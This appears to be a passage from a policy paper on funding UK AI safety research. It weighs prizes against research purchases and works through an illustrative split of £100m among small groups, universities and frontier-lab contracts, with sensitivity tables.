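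Prizes let teams choose their own methods and pay only for success. If ten teams each spend £200,000 competing for a £1m prize, the government gets £2m of research for £1m, provided that the teams would not have done it anyway. But nine of them receive nothing, so a group without reserves cannot afford to enter. Small entry grants for promising teams would help. A prize also needs a test that teams cannot pass just by tailoring their methods to it, and such a test is hard to devise for safety research.

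British ministers already use research purchases and prizes in other parts of AI policy. According to techUK, the autumn 2026 Budget includes £80m to buy research from British companies that could solve problems for the government, and £15m for a prize that will focus first on healthcare. techUK argues that badly designed contracts keep many firms from selling to the government. A safety programme could shut out small groups in the same way if it copied the paperwork for large purchases.

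### Dividing £100m

A funder gets the most from a fixed budget when the last pound given to each type of recipient achieves the same amount. If it achieved more with one type than another, moving money to that type would improve the overall result. The following example, with invented numbers, divides £100m among small independent groups, university teams and contracts with frontier labs.

Assume that usefulness falls as a type of recipient gets more money, because the funder picks the best proposals first. If it has already given x million pounds to one type:

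value of the next £1m = additionality × usefulness ÷ √x

Usefulness here means the usefulness of the best proposals. Quadrupling the money for one type halves the value of its next million. The next million is equally valuable for all three types when each type's share of the budget is proportional to (additionality × usefulness)².

| | Small groups | University teams | Lab contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
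| Additionality | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Usefulness | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Additionality × usefulness | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The same, squared | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Best share of £100m | £51m | £29m | £20m |

At these amounts, the next £1m is worth about 0.11 in all three. Labs get £20m even though their research is only 2.5 times as useful as small groups' research and would have to be four times as useful to provide the same value per pound. Once small groups have received about £2.6m, their next proposal is no better than the best lab contract.

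The split changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Small groups | University teams | Lab contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £51m | £29m | £20m |
| Donors would have paid for more of the small groups' work (additionality 0.4) | £21m | £47m | £32m |
| Better contracts double the labs' additionality to 0.4 | £32m | £18m | £50m |
| The labs' additionality is only 0.1 | £60m | £34m | £6m |
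| Small groups can use no more than £30m | £30m | £41m | £29m |
| Returns fall faster (doubling the money halves the value of the next £1m) | £42m | £32m | £26m |

The limit on small groups may be the most realistic of these changes. At the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000, £51m would pay for about 114 grants, but AISI shortlisted only 101 proposals worldwide from applicants of every kind.

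The total value changes much less than the split. In the original example, giving each type a third of the money achieves only 2 per cent less than the best split, while giving everything to small groups achieves 28 per cent less. If the funder uses the original split and the small groups' additionality is really 0.4, it achieves about 5 per cent less than the best split for that case. Putting all the money into one type is therefore a bigger risk than getting the proportions somewhat wrong. This depends on the types having different ideas, because if small groups and universities would do the same projects, funding one lowers the value of funding the other and there is less to gain from dividing the money.

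A funder can apply the principle without knowing any of these numbers. After each round, it can compare the weakest proposal it funded from each type of recipient with the best it rejected from the other types, considering what each applicant would have done without the money. If the best rejected university project looks better than the weakest funded lab project, the funder should move some money from labs to universities in the next round.
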